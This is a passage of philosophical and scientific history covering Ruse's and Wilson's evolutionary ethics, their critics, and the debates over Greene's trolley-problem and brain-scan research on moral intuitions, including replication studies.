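Ruse answered these criticisms by dropping the promise of a better code. As early as 1987 he wrote that evolution "explains (not justifies) morality", and that anyone who grasps the explanation will see that it was a mistake to demand a justification. *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (Ruse, 2009) defends this position more fully. In it, Ruse accepts Hume's gap, which he and Wilson had called "debilitating" in 1986. He says he does not break the rule against deriving morality from evolution, because he does not think morality has a foundation in evolution or in anything else.

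This separates him from Wilson as well as from Spencer. Ruse reports that Wilson was unmoved by Hume's gap because scientists often pass from one kind of statement to another. They start with the motion of molecules in a container and end with its temperature and pressure, so Wilson saw no reason not to start with people's need for forests and end with a duty to preserve them. Physicists, however, have a testable theory of how temperature depends on the motion of molecules. Ruse suspects that Wilson, like Spencer, fills this gap with a belief that evolution is progress and that people ought to keep it going. He doubts that evolution is progress, since the virus that causes AIDS is far more successful than the gorilla but nobody thinks it morally superior.

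Ruse wrote in 1995 that "No ethical statement is true", as Lahti (1998) notes in *An Appraisal of Naturalism in Contemporary Meta-Ethics*, but he also insists that morality exists and that people really are moral. He thinks the illusion is our belief that moral feelings correspond to something outside us. He compares morality to baseball, in which a team's turn ends after three outs and there is no higher authority to appeal to. The difference is that we can choose to play tennis instead, but human nature gives us no such choice about morality.

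Ruse has two main arguments that there is nothing outside us for moral feelings to match. One is an analogy with the First World War, when many bereaved families visited spiritualists and heard comforting messages from dead soldiers. Once we understand how grief led them to hear the voices, we have no reason to think the dead were speaking. He thinks moral feelings are similar, since we need them to cooperate and would have them whether or not they were true.

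But people had other reasons to distrust the spiritualists. Ruse mentions families who received messages from a son who later turned out to be alive in a field hospital, which shows that the method gives false results. Nobody can check a moral feeling in this way. A belief may also be both comforting and true, such as a mother's belief that her son loved her. So the analogy gives some reason to doubt moral beliefs but does not show that they are false. Similarly, *Debunking morality* (Lillehammer, 2003) questions whether facts about people's moral sensibility could make all moral judgments false.

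In his other argument, Ruse describes a morality that humans might have evolved, and names it after John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s. On Ruse's telling, Dulles felt morally obliged to hate the Russians and knew that they hated him, but mutual fear prevented war. Humans might likewise have evolved to think it their highest duty to hate their neighbours, while staying peaceful for fear of revenge. If there were an objective morality, it might be this one, and we would never know. But Ruse says that most people take "objective morality" to mean something that decent people can discover if they try. A morality that might be hidden from all of us contradicts that meaning, so he concludes that no objective morality exists.

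This argument depends on his definition. A moral realist can say that moral truths, like truths about distant galaxies, may be hard or even impossible for us to discover. If so, the Dulles case, like the question about cannibalism, is a reason to doubt our moral knowledge.

Lahti judges Ruse's theory implausible both as biology and as ethics, and recommends testing such theories against how people experience morality. People experience moral demands as more than feelings, but Ruse's theory predicts this too, because the illusion works only if it is convincing. Their experience therefore cannot show whether Ruse or a moral realist is right.

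Ruse's view also raises a practical worry. He says that morality would soon collapse if everyone thought it was mere emotion, yet he publishes books telling people that it has no foundation. He replies that human nature is too strong for philosophy to overcome, just as Hume's doubts about the external world seemed cold and ridiculous to him after a few hours of dinner and backgammon. Ruse is fairly confident that his readers will not rape and pillage. He may be right, but that makes it less clear that cooperation ever depended on the belief that morality is objective.

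Ruse still thinks that biology can help people with moral questions. Some moral theories imply that we should feed ten African children rather than one North American child if the cost is the same, even if the one child is our own. Ruse observes that Hume's view, that duty follows the natural strength of affection, fits our biology much better, and he says that biology can clarify what we "really think and want". But if no moral feeling has any justification, then neither a parent's partiality nor the competing concern for strangers is justified. A biologist can tell the parent which feeling is older or more widespread, but on Ruse's own theory that is not a reason to follow it.

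Ruse has kept his main view, and Ruse (2017) again denies that evolutionary ethics is objective in any absolute sense. Kitcher came to think that how evolution bears on metaethics depends on historical details nobody yet knows, a position Ruse regards as hedging. Unlike Ruse, Wilson did not give up hope of a better morality. In *Consilience*, five years after Kitcher's essay, he argued that the gap between "is" and "ought" was no obstacle to a science of ethics.

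## Wilson's Consilience and its critics, 1998 onward

Only one of the twelve chapters in Wilson's *Consilience* is about ethics and religion, and its argument relies on a larger thesis about knowledge. Wilson took the word "consilience", literally a "jumping together", from the English philosopher William Whewell, who introduced it in 1840 for a test of scientific theories. A theory passes the test if scientists devise it to explain one class of facts and then find that it also explains another. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, explained both the orbits of the planets and the slow wobble of the earth's axis. Wilson used the word to mean linking facts and theories from all disciplines, including the humanities, into one explanation.

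Wilson claimed that physics could in principle explain everything tangible, from stars to governments, however many steps the explanation needed. He admitted that this is a metaphysical view, that few scientists and philosophers share it, and that its best support is the past success of the natural sciences.

One of Wilson's first examples is the world's shrinking forest reserves, which governments do not know how best to regulate. He thought governments needed to move easily from ecology to moral reasoning, to the biology behind that reasoning, and to the social institutions that carry out a policy, but specialists in these fields hardly understand one another. This fairly describes what the villagers and their advisers need, but it does not show that anyone could derive the moral part from the rest.

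### Why Wilson thought the Enlightenment failed

Wilson saw his project as a return to the Enlightenment, whose thinkers, he said, "got it mostly right the first time". They had believed in a lawful material world, the unity of knowledge and unlimited human progress. He dated the movement's end to 29 March 1794, when Condorcet died in a prison cell after fleeing the revolutionary government he had tried to serve.

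Part of Wilson's explanation is political. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had argued that a free people forms a "general will" and may force dissenters to conform to it. Robespierre and the Jacobins acted on this idea during the Terror, when they imprisoned some 300,000 people, of whom 17,000 died within the year. Wilson also thought that people found a religion of pure reason "bloodless", that the Romantic poets and philosophers offered them something warmer, and that scientists became too specialised to care about unity.

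In *The Coherence of Knowledge*, a 1998 address to Harvard students, Wilson said that the Enlightenment had also failed because scholars knew too little to trace causes from the brain to the mind, or from the mind to culture. He thought that brain scientists, geneticists and evolutionary biologists were beginning to do so. Condorcet, he said, had believed that the environment entirely shapes the mind, so that people could make themselves whatever they pleased. This is a little unfair to Condorcet, who suspected that parents pass on intelligence and moral sensibility to their children.

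The history also fits some Enlightenment thinkers better than others. In the interview *The Ionian Instauration*, Miele (1998) suggested to Wilson that the belief in perfectibility was French and that Hume's Scottish Enlightenment was different. Wilson agreed and called the idea that one system can perfect humanity one of the most dangerous of the twentieth century. This is a good reason not to design a society around an unrealistic view of human nature. But it is not clear that knowing more biology would have restrained Robespierre, who claimed that the laws of justice were engraved on every human heart.

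Twentieth-century eugenicists appealed to biology, though much of it was false. Kaufman points out that Wilson wrote in 1978 of a future "democratically contrived eugenics", and replies that eugenics had flourished in the democratic United States before the Nazis copied it. Wilson trusted open debate to prevent another Terror, which is a sensible safeguard but a political principle rather than a discovery about the brain.

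### Does knowledge need unifying?

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought there was no problem for consilience to solve. In "Against Unity", published in the *Wilson Quarterly* in 1998, he argued that people develop different vocabularies for different purposes, and that a culture is not in trouble when its physicists, critics and lawyers work separately. As a pragmatist, he judged vocabularies by their usefulness. His argument works well against the idea that all specialisation is a kind of decay, but less well against the forest example, where ignorance of a neighbouring field can lead to bad policy.

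Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, reviewed the book in the *London Review of Books* the same year. He separated two claims that Wilson tended to run together, that everything is made of physical stuff and that physics can in principle replace the explanations given by every other science. Fodor thought the second did not follow from the first. He had given the best-known argument for this in 1974, using Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but people have paid with coins, notes, shells and cheques, which have nothing physical in common that would explain why the law holds. Promises, too, have no common physical form, since people make them by speaking, signing or nodding. Mertz (1998), in *Response To Edward O. Wilson's "The Biological Basis of Morality"*, similarly objects that sciences explain the world at many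 independent levels.

Wilson half agreed. He wrote that biologists could not yet predict a protein's shape from its atoms, and that complex things have patterns one cannot foresee from their parts. When Miele pressed him, he said that such patterns are predictable in theory but would usually take enormous computing power. Biologists can now predict most protein shapes with AI systems, but these systems learned from known structures and did not work up from physics. Larry Arnhart, an American political scientist who admires Wilson, argues in *Evolution and Ethics* (1999) that Wilson used two notions of consilience: a stronger one, in which physics explains everything, and a weaker one, in which explanations at each level must be consistent with those below. Arnhart thinks only the weaker one is plausible, and that it is enough for ethics. This seems right. A moral theory should not contradict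 what biologists know, but a great many moral theories meet that condition.

### Empiricists and transcendentalists

*The Biological Basis of Morality* (Wilson, 1998), a version of the ethics chapter published in *The Atlantic* in April 1998, reduces centuries of debate to a choice between two views. Transcendentalists think that moral guidelines exist outside the human mind, whether or not God put them there, while empiricists think that people invented them. Wilson counts Kant, Moore and John Rawls as transcendentalists, and himself, Aristotle, Hume and Darwin as empiricists.

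Wilson thought evidence would decide between empiricism and transcendentalism. Empiricism wins if biologists can explain moral behaviour by evolution and events in the brain; otherwise, he said, we must accept a transcendentalist explanation. He favoured empiricism because he thought it already covered the most facts about moral behaviour with the fewest separate assumptions, but he added, "I may be wrong".

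Wilson's test combines two questions: how people came to have moral beliefs, and whether any of those beliefs are true independently of what people think. A physical explanation of every moral belief would answer only the first. Boyd and Railton accept that human brains and cultures produced moral beliefs, but also think some of them are true whatever anyone thinks. Their view doesn't fit Wilson's scheme, and neither does expressivism, which denies that moral judgments describe guidelines, whether independent of the mind or made by it.

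The scheme also misplaces Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree to under fair conditions. That question is closer to Wilson's own talk of a social contract than to a law that exists outside the human mind. Wilson complained that Rawls "ventured no thought" on where the human brain comes from, but Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the capacity for a sense of justice is an adaptation produced by natural selection.

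In *E.O. Wilson on the Foundations of Ethics* (2000), the philosopher Torin Alter accuses Wilson of the genetic fallacy, which is to conclude that a belief is false, or that nobody can justify it, merely from how people came to hold it. "Genetic" here refers to origins, not genes. The German chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. The dream was no evidence for the ring, but other chemists tested the idea and found that it was right.

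Wilson recognised this for religion, writing that biologists might explain how a mind came to have religious beliefs, "although that alone would not disprove the logic of transcendentalism". Alter observes that the same is true of ethics. Wilson could still say, as he and Ruse had, that moral facts are redundant once biologists have explained moral beliefs, but naturalists such as Boyd think that moral facts help explain those beliefs.

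### "Ought" as shorthand

Wilson's answer to Hume was to translate the word "ought". He held that it is "just shorthand for one kind of factual statement", about what a society first chose, or was forced, to do and then codified. If so, there is no gap to cross, because a statement about what we ought to do is already a statement about what is. (He also accused his opponents of a mistake in relying on the "naturalistic fallacy", by which he meant any step from is to ought, not Moore's error about defining "good".)

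He illustrated this with adultery. Agreement hardens by stages, and the "ought" becomes stronger. Wilson's version in the *Atlantic* runs:

| What people say about adultery | How strong the "ought" is |
|---|---|
| It doesn't feel right and may lead to trouble. | Maybe we ought not. |
| It causes guilt, and people generally disapprove of it. | We probably ought not. |
| It is against the law. | We almost certainly ought not. |
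| God commands us to avoid it. | We absolutely ought not. |

This is a believable account of how some customs become sacred, but it fails to explain what "ought" means. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck feels guilty, he knows his neighbours would despise him, the law forbids it, and he expects to go to hell. On Wilson's scale, Huck absolutely ought not to help Jim. The scale measures how much pressure a society puts on Huck, but most readers think that society was pressing him to do the wrong thing.

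The translation also makes it impossible to criticise a whole society. Suppose a reformer in a slave-owning country says, "We ought to abolish slavery." In Wilson's terms, this means that the society has chosen abolition and codified it, which is false until the reformer succeeds. Alter imagines that humans had evolved in conditions so strange that torturing children helped people to survive, and that a society had codified the practice. On Wilson's account, torture for fun would then have been obligatory, or at least permissible. Such a society may not be possible, but Huck's slave-owning society existed.

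Wilson did not hold consistently to the translation. He wrote that farming societies, once they had kings and priests, turned old ethical codes into coercive rules that always favoured the ruling classes. He clearly thought this was bad, although by his definition people ought to follow the new rules. He also said that "ought" expresses the public will, which can become wiser as people learn more about human nature. Perhaps, then, we ought to do what our society *would* choose if it understood itself and the consequences of its choices. This theory is much better, and it resembles Railton's. But it means that what is right does not depend on what anyone has chosen, so Wilson could no longer discover it by studying existing codes.

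### Five hunters

Wilson still had to explain why people feel bound by these codes. He began with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The police question two gang members separately about a murder. Each can go free by informing on the other, but if both inform, neither gets immunity. Wilson said they would stay silent because they had agreed to. But an agreement does not by itself change what each gains by talking. Silence makes sense only if they fear the gang's revenge or care about loyalty, and loyalty is one of the things he was trying to explain.

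He then imagined a Stone Age band of five hunters who share what they kill. One of them considers hunting antelope alone. If he succeeds, he will have five times the meat he would get from the band's kill. But he is much less likely to succeed alone, and the others will resent him, so he stays.

To use invented figures, if a band of five has a 60 percent chance of killing an animal, each man can expect 0.6/5 = 0.12 of an animal. A man with a 5 percent chance on his own can expect 0.05, so he should stay even if he is completely selfish. If his chance alone is 20 percent, he can expect 0.20, and he will stay only if the others' resentment would be worse for him than losing 0.08 of an animal. So the example explains why hunters stay together, but in the first case no moral feeling is needed.

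A harder case is the man who stays but hangs back from the dangerous work. Suppose that each man who hangs back lowers the band's chance by 10 percentage points, and that the risk and effort of doing his part are equivalent to losing 0.05 of an animal. By hanging back, he gives up only 0.10/5 = 0.02 of an animal in meat and avoids risk and effort worth 0.05, whatever the others do. But if all five reason this way, the band's chance falls to 10 percent and each expects 0.02, whereas if all do their part each expects 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. This is a real dilemma, and a tendency to be ashamed of hanging back would help the band solve it.

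Wilson next supposed that some people inherit a stronger tendency to cooperate. He said there was abundant historical evidence that cooperative people live longer and have more children, and concluded that genes for cooperation would have spread until they predominated. He did not present that evidence, and the shirker in the example does better than his companions. Cooperation will spread only if the others notice shirkers and punish or exclude them, or if bands with few shirkers replace bands with many. Wilson relied on both explanations, but by 2012 he relied mainly on competition between groups.

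Alter notes that the story is old. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon argues that people agreed to be just because each feared suffering injustice more than they hoped to profit from it. Glaucon then asks why a man who could make himself invisible should keep the agreement. Wilson explains why most of us would feel bad about breaking it, but he gives no reason why a man who feels nothing and will never be caught should keep it.

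### Which instincts should people follow?

Wilson knew that the tendency to cooperate has a dark side. People evolved to trust those they know, and they are quick to see strangers as enemies. He called this instinct badly suited to modern life and "persistently dangerous". He also thought that existing moral codes were "a mess" of old instincts and later rules, and that to improve them scientists should study four topics:

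- **Definition:** psychologists should describe the moral sentiments precisely, and then physiologists should find the nerve activity and hormones behind them.
- **Genetics:** geneticists should measure how far differences in moral behaviour are hereditary, and eventually identify the genes.
- **Development:** researchers should study how ethical systems arose in different cultures, and how moral thinking develops in individuals who grow up in them.
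- **Deep history:** evolutionary biologists should find out why the sentiments exist at all.

Wilson hoped that the results would help to answer the important questions of how to rank the moral instincts, which to subdue and how far, and which to support by law. But we cannot learn which to subdue from a full description of the instinct to protect a child and the instinct to attack a stranger, as Huxley had already argued about the philanthropist and the thief. Kaufman, in *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson*, argues that if moral principles are only feelings, we have no criterion for preferring love and trust to greed and hatred.

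Wilson's best attempt to get from is to ought was about incest. He told Miele that we know how much harm inbreeding does to children, and that people reared together usually lose sexual interest in each other, as do all the other primates whose sexual behaviour scientists have closely studied. He thought these facts should settle that incest is impermissible. The aversion cannot justify that conclusion, since hostility to strangers also goes deep and Wilson wanted to subdue it. The harm to children is a good reason, but only with the premise that people ought not to harm their children. It also gives no reason against incest between adults who cannot have children, so Wilson's conclusion is broader than his evidence.

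Miele then asked about a powerful middle-aged man who has an affair with a young subordinate. Wilson replied that nobody in their right mind would say people should do whatever they feel inclined to. He thought moral rules come from contract and consensus, and that people should be especially cautious in forming a consensus about their evolved tendencies. So he did not make the crude mistake some critics attributed to him, but he had moved the decision about what is right from biology to public agreement.

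Stephen Pope, a Catholic theologian who spoke at a 2000 session marking the 25th anniversary of *Sociobiology*, offers Wilson a better defence. In *E. O. Wilson as Moralist*, Pope (2001) suggests that Wilson assumed a premise everyone shares, that we want to survive and be happy. Science can then tell us how. Pope replies that wanting something does not make it right to pursue, and that people disagree about what real happiness is. He concludes that science will always "underdetermine" ethics, meaning the same findings are compatible with more than one moral conclusion. He also calls Wilson a commonsense consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results. On this reading, Wilson is a useful guide to environmental policy, where predictions matter, but less useful when mercy conflicts with justice.

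### The forecast

Wilson did not claim to know what the better code would contain, but he was sure that people would reach it democratically, because "history is moving decisively in that direction". He expected this to take generations, because people are slow to give up old beliefs. He hoped that the code would be global, unlike the mostly tribal codes of the major religions, and that people would eventually treat the agreed rules as sacred while remaining willing to revise them.

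This has not held up very well. Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, reported in 2025 that global freedom had declined for the nineteenth straight year. Some moral opinions have also changed much faster than he expected. Gallup polls found that support for same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015. Biologists may have contributed by studying whether sexual orientation is inborn, but so did lawyers, churches, television and the many people who told their families that they were gay.

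Wilson named overpopulation and the environment as one issue on which he expected the facts to produce agreement. Fertility has since fallen below the replacement level in more than half of the world's countries, and several governments that once worried about too many births now worry about too few. A consensus based on a forecast does not last if the forecast fails. Even a correct forecast of what people will agree on does not show that they will be right. Kaufman complains that Wilson wanted a revolution in ethics but offered predictions instead of the prescriptions it required.

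### Natural law and the religious critics

Arnhart thinks Wilson's position was stronger than his critics allowed because it belonged to an old tradition of basing ethics on human nature, which included Aristotle, Hume and Adam Smith. Arnhart also places Thomas Aquinas in this tradition, though Wilson had counted the medieval theologian among the transcendentalists. Aquinas believed that God is the ultimate cause of everything, but he also thought people can know natural law from their own inclinations, without revelation. He argued, for instance, that marriage is natural because human children need long care from both parents. He thought having several wives was only partly natural, since it provides for children but makes the wives jealous. Arnhart says a Darwinian would reason in much the same way.

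This is the most attractive version of Wilson's position. It explains why ethics should vary with circumstances and still have a common core, and it leaves hard cases to practical judgment. But it does not solve the problem of how to rank desires. In *Darwinian Natural Right* (1998), Arnhart argued that the good is the desirable and listed twenty natural desires, including parental care, friendship and war. He needs practical wisdom to decide how much room to give each, but a person with practical wisdom already judges well what is worth wanting.

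Many Christian critics objected that Wilson's ethics leaves out God's law and human freedom. In *Consilience*, Wilson had written a speech for an imagined believer, who warns that without God people will think everything is permitted. He answered that people have also used God's authority to justify slavery and genocide, and that nobody had shown unbelievers to be less law-abiding than believers of the same social class. These are fair replies about conduct, but they do not settle whether God exists or whether moral law depends on him. The Kentucky farmer and writer Wendell Berry complained in *Life Is a Miracle* (2000) that Wilson treated every mystery as a problem that scientists had not yet solved. Berry also thought that people who regard living things as machines will find it easier to misuse them.

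Kaufman finds Wilson inconsistent on freedom, since Wilson called free will an illusion but urged people to choose their future wisely. Wilson told Miele that no practical computer could predict a person's actions from their brain, and that people are therefore free for ordinary purposes. But being unable to predict our choices doesn't show that we control them. Arnhart gives a better answer. He defines freedom as the ability to compare possible actions and choose among them according to one's own desires, which an evolved brain can do.

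### Group selection and *The Social Conquest of Earth*

In 1998 Wilson told Miele that kin selection was powerful and well supported, though he thought sociobiology could do without it. In 2010 he and two Harvard mathematical biologists, Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita, argued in *Nature* that kin selection theory was unnecessary. The next year 137 biologists signed a reply defending it. Many biologists think that kin selection and group selection are often two ways of calculating the same thing, since groups of relatives share genes, and that the choice between them is partly a matter of convenience.

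Wilson presented his new view to general readers in *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012). He returned to Darwin's idea that selfish people do better within a tribe but loyal tribes defeat selfish ones. He argued that neither selection between individuals nor selection between groups could win completely, because the first alone would dissolve societies and the second alone would make people like ants. He concluded that selection between individuals had produced much of what we call sin, and selection between groups most of what we call virtue.

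Wilson's account explains well why people feel torn, but it is a poor guide to which side to take. It holds that competition between groups also produced the hatred of outsiders. A soldier who massacres a village to help his tribe shows the traits that make groups win. Wilson rightly judged tribal hatred to be bad because of what it does to people, but he could not have learned that from the level at which selection acted. Kaufman notes that the book ends with a call for "simple decency", though decency has always been hard to define.

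### Wilson's four topics by 2026

Wilson died in December 2021. Researchers have studied all four of his topics extensively, but several of the most striking early findings have not held up.

The search for hormones behind moral feeling has been the most disappointing. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray containing either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo. The men could then entrust money to a stranger, who was free to keep it. Of those given oxytocin, 45 percent entrusted the maximum, compared with 21 percent of the others, but each group had only 29 men. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people and found no such effect overall.

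Geneticists have confirmed that heredity influences moral sentiments but have identified almost none of the genes involved. In 2007 Björn Wallace and colleagues studied Swedish twins and attributed more than 40 percent of the variation in how people respond to unfair offers of money to genetic differences. In 2018 Varun Warrier and colleagues compared the DNA of about 47,000 people who had completed a questionnaire on empathy. Common genetic variants accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in their scores, but the researchers could not confidently identify any single variant responsible. Probably thousands of variants each have a tiny effect. If so, finding the "prescribing genes" that Wilson hoped to identify will not explain much about any particular moral sentiment.

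Research on children has gone better. In 2015 Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues offered sweets to 866 pairs of children in seven countries and let one child in each pair reject an unequal division. In every country, older children tended to reject a division that gave them less than their partner. Only in Canada, Uganda and the United States did they also tend to reject one that gave them more. Wilson wanted results like this, which show both a widespread tendency and a feature that varies with culture. The evidence for moral judgment in infants is weaker. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a shape that helped another up a hill and a shape that pushed it down, and 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper. When 37 laboratories later ran a similar test on more than 500 infants, only about half chose the helper.

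Deep history remains the hardest topic because moral feelings leave no fossils. Wilson's account of altruism requires prehistoric groups to have fought or replaced one another often. In 2009 the economist Samuel Bowles estimated, from archaeological sites and studies of recent hunter-gatherers, that warfare caused about 14 percent of deaths, enough for costly altruism to spread. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers and found that lone killers had committed more than half of them, mostly for personal reasons. If those societies resemble our ancestors, war may have been too rare to support Wilson's account. Bowles's estimate, if right, would explain why people die for their tribe, a loyalty Wilson hoped they would learn to extend to everyone else.

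## Evolution and brain data as grounds for doubting moral beliefs, 2001 to the present

Wilson wanted to learn where moral feelings come from so that people could write a better moral code. Since 2001, several psychologists and philosophers have instead used research on evolution and the brain to argue that people should stop trusting some or all of their moral beliefs because of how those beliefs arose.

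An argument that a belief loses its justification because of how people came to hold it is a debunking argument. It needs two premises:

1. A causal premise: a certain process led people to hold the belief.
2. An epistemic premise, meaning one about knowledge and justification: this process does not track the truth, so it would probably have led them to the belief whether or not the belief was true.

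If both are right, people should give up the belief unless they have other grounds for it. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. A woman who learns that someone once slipped her this pill, and who can think of no other reason for her belief, should stop being sure of it until she has looked it up. Napoleon did lose, so the argument does not show that her belief is false. A careful debunker claims only that a belief lacks support, and so avoids the genetic fallacy of which Alter accused Wilson.

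Probability theory shows why the second premise matters. Let *T* be a claim and *B* the fact that someone believes it. Then

odds of *T* given *B* = earlier odds of *T* × P(*B* if *T* is true) / P(*B* if *T* is false).

Suppose a good historian would believe a claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Learning that she believes it multiplies the odds that it is true by nine. The pill produces the belief with probability 1 in either case, so the odds don't change.

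Only the causal premise is scientific. A psychologist can find out what leads people to think that cruelty is wrong. But filling in the formula also requires saying what people would think if cruelty were not wrong, and no experiment can create that situation.

### Greene's trolleys

The American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene began with two imaginary cases that Philippa Foot and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson had made famous. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and you can hit a switch that sends it down another track, where it will kill one. In the second, you are on a footbridge beside a very large stranger, and you can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. Most people think you may hit the switch but may not push the stranger.

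Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that justifies treating the cases differently. One suggestion is that the man on the bridge is used to stop the trolley, whereas the death on the other track is a side effect. Thomson answered with a case in which the side track loops back, so that the trolley would still reach the five if the one man's body did not stop it. Most people think you may turn the trolley here too.

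Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), looks for the cause of these judgments instead of a justification. He thinks people feel a quick emotional alarm at the idea of pushing a man to his death, but not at the idea of hitting a switch, which lets them calmly count the lives. He calls judgments of the first kind deontological, because people defend them by appeal to rights and duties, and judgments of the second kind consequentialist, because they depend on an act's results.

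Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, describes the brain-scanning experiments. Nine volunteers took part in the first, nine others in the second, and a 2004 study added 32. The scanner tracked oxygenated blood, a fairly accurate sign of which parts of the brain are active. Each volunteer read about sixty dilemmas and had up to 46 seconds to decide whether an action was "appropriate". About twenty were "personal" moral dilemmas, in which the action would seriously injure particular people and would do more than redirect an existing threat. About twenty were other moral dilemmas, and the rest were not moral, such as deciding which way to steer a turnip harvester.

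Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that neuroscientists associate with emotion, including the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. Impersonal dilemmas produced more in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and parietal lobe, which people use for reasoning and holding information in mind. Volunteers took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of a personal harm and 5.0 seconds to disapprove of one. Greene inferred that those who approved had needed time to overcome their emotional response.

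The 2004 study used harder cases. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all, and a mother can keep her crying baby quiet only by smothering it. People disagree about this case and answer slowly. Those who approved of the killing showed more activity in the brain's reasoning areas than those who did not.

Greene explains the alarm by evolution. Our ancestors could hit, push and strangle one another long before they could reason abstractly, and they depended on cooperation, so natural selection may well have given them a strong aversion to such violence. They had no experience of killing with a switch. In 2005 the Australian utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer asked why it should matter whether someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago. Both men concluded that people should distrust the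 intuition against pushing and judge acts by their results.

Greene adds that much deontological philosophy is rationalisation. He cites an experiment in which shoppers choosing among identical pairs of tights tended to pick those on the right and said they did so because the knit was better.

### Problems with the data

Berker found several weaknesses in this evidence. One of the emotional areas, the posterior cingulate, was *more* active when volunteers gave the consequentialist answer to a personal dilemma. The response times were also misleading, because some of the personal dilemmas were hardly dilemmas, such as whether to push a nasty boss off a building to be rid of him.

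Such cases can distort an average. Suppose twenty people consider the footbridge, ten approve and ten disapprove, and all take 7 seconds. The same twenty consider the boss, and all say no in 4 seconds. The average time for approval is 7 seconds. The average for disapproval is (10 × 7 + 20 × 4)/30 = 5 seconds, although approving of the footbridge case took no longer than rejecting it. When Greene's team removed the easy cases, they found no reliable difference between approval and disapproval times. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the original data and concluded that they did not support the prediction.

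The classification of the dilemmas was also doubtful. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to sort them. Most saw a conflict between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only five of the nineteen personal dilemmas used in both of the first two experiments. Greene later accepted that the definition of "personal" did not work. Berker nonetheless thinks the scans suggest something like Greene's two processes may exist.

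### What the scans add to the argument

Berker's main objection would stand even if the data were perfect. He asks how the existence of two processes in the brain could show that one of them is a bad guide to morality.

Emotions are not necessarily unreliable guides to morality, because a person's horror at an act may be how they recognise that it is wrong. Psychologists know that some mental shortcuts lead people astray about probability because they can work out the right probabilities. Nobody has an agreed list of right answers in ethics, so it is harder to show that emotional responses are shortcuts that fail in the same way. An evolutionary origin would not be a reason to distrust only the intuition against pushing, because the intuition that five deaths are worse than one presumably has an evolutionary history too.

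The best version of Greene and Singer's argument, Berker thinks, goes like this:

1. The intuition against pushing responds to whether a harm is "up close and personal".
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So the intuition responds to something morally irrelevant, and people should give it no weight.

The first premise is about what people respond to, and a researcher can test it by changing the story and asking them again. It makes no difference which part of the brain responds. The second premise is a moral judgment, and it comes from reflection, not brain scans. A defender of rights can also reply that people who only count lives ignore a relevant fact, that the man on the bridge is a separate person whose life is not theirs to sacrifice. The old disagreement between the two moral theories then remains unresolved.

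Berker does accept that brain scans can be indirectly useful. If a brain region that people use to tell intended from accidental acts is active while volunteers consider certain dilemmas, researchers have a clue about what the volunteers are noticing. But the scan can't help researchers decide whether what the volunteers notice matters morally.

This seems right about brain scans, but psychology can still be useful. Greene's best example is an experiment by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein. They gave volunteers ten dollars each and then took the money back from some of them. The others could share theirs with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and some knew they would draw it afterwards. Those who already had a number gave 60 percent more on average. Nobody thinks the timing of the draw matters morally, so anyone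 who learns about its effect has a reason to correct for it. The footbridge case is harder because people disagree about which of its features matter.

### A lever instead of a push

An obvious test is to keep the footbridge but remove the push. Suppose the stranger stands on a trapdoor and you can drop him onto the track by pulling a lever. He still dies in the same way and for the same purpose.

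Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tried several such variants. Greene gave the results as percentages in his book *Moral Tribes* (2013):

| How the man falls | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| You push him with your hands | 31% |
| You push him with a pole | 33% |
| You open the trapdoor from beside him | 59% |
| You open the trapdoor from far away | 63% |

Touch and distance had little effect on people's moral judgments in the experiment. Their judgments depended on whether the agent's own muscles moved the victim, a factor the researchers call personal force. Few people would defend this distinction as a moral principle, so the experiment supports Greene's argument better than the brain scans did.

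But the results also pose a problem for Greene. About two in five people still objected to the trapdoor, and personal force cannot explain why. It also mattered whether the agent meant to use the man. According to a report in The Psychologist, volunteers were less harsh if the agent knocked him off the bridge by accident while running to reach a switch. The researchers concluded that "something special happens when intention and personal force co-occur". Whether someone intends a death is not obviously irrelevant, since courts treat it as part of the difference between murder and manslaughter. So part of the intuition against pushing may be worth keeping. Greene's *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016) lists other results that personal force does not explain. For example, people hate to fire even a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is more like hitting a switch than like pushing.

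Berker suggested a different explanation for the 2009 results. Volunteers who disapproved also tended to doubt that killing the one would save the five. This doubt is reasonable, because a large person's body would not reliably stop a trolley.

In 2022 a team led by the psychologist Bence Bago published a replication in 45 countries, on every inhabited continent. People rated the action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable) in a trolley story and a similar one about a speedboat. The first study had 7,744 participants before exclusions. Personal force made the action less acceptable in Western, Eastern and Southern countries. Combining force with intention had a clear additional effect in Western countries, but the evidence elsewhere was inconclusive.

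This is good evidence that the effect of personal force is widespread, as one would expect if the alarm evolved. It does not prove that the alarm is inborn, because parents everywhere teach small children not to push.

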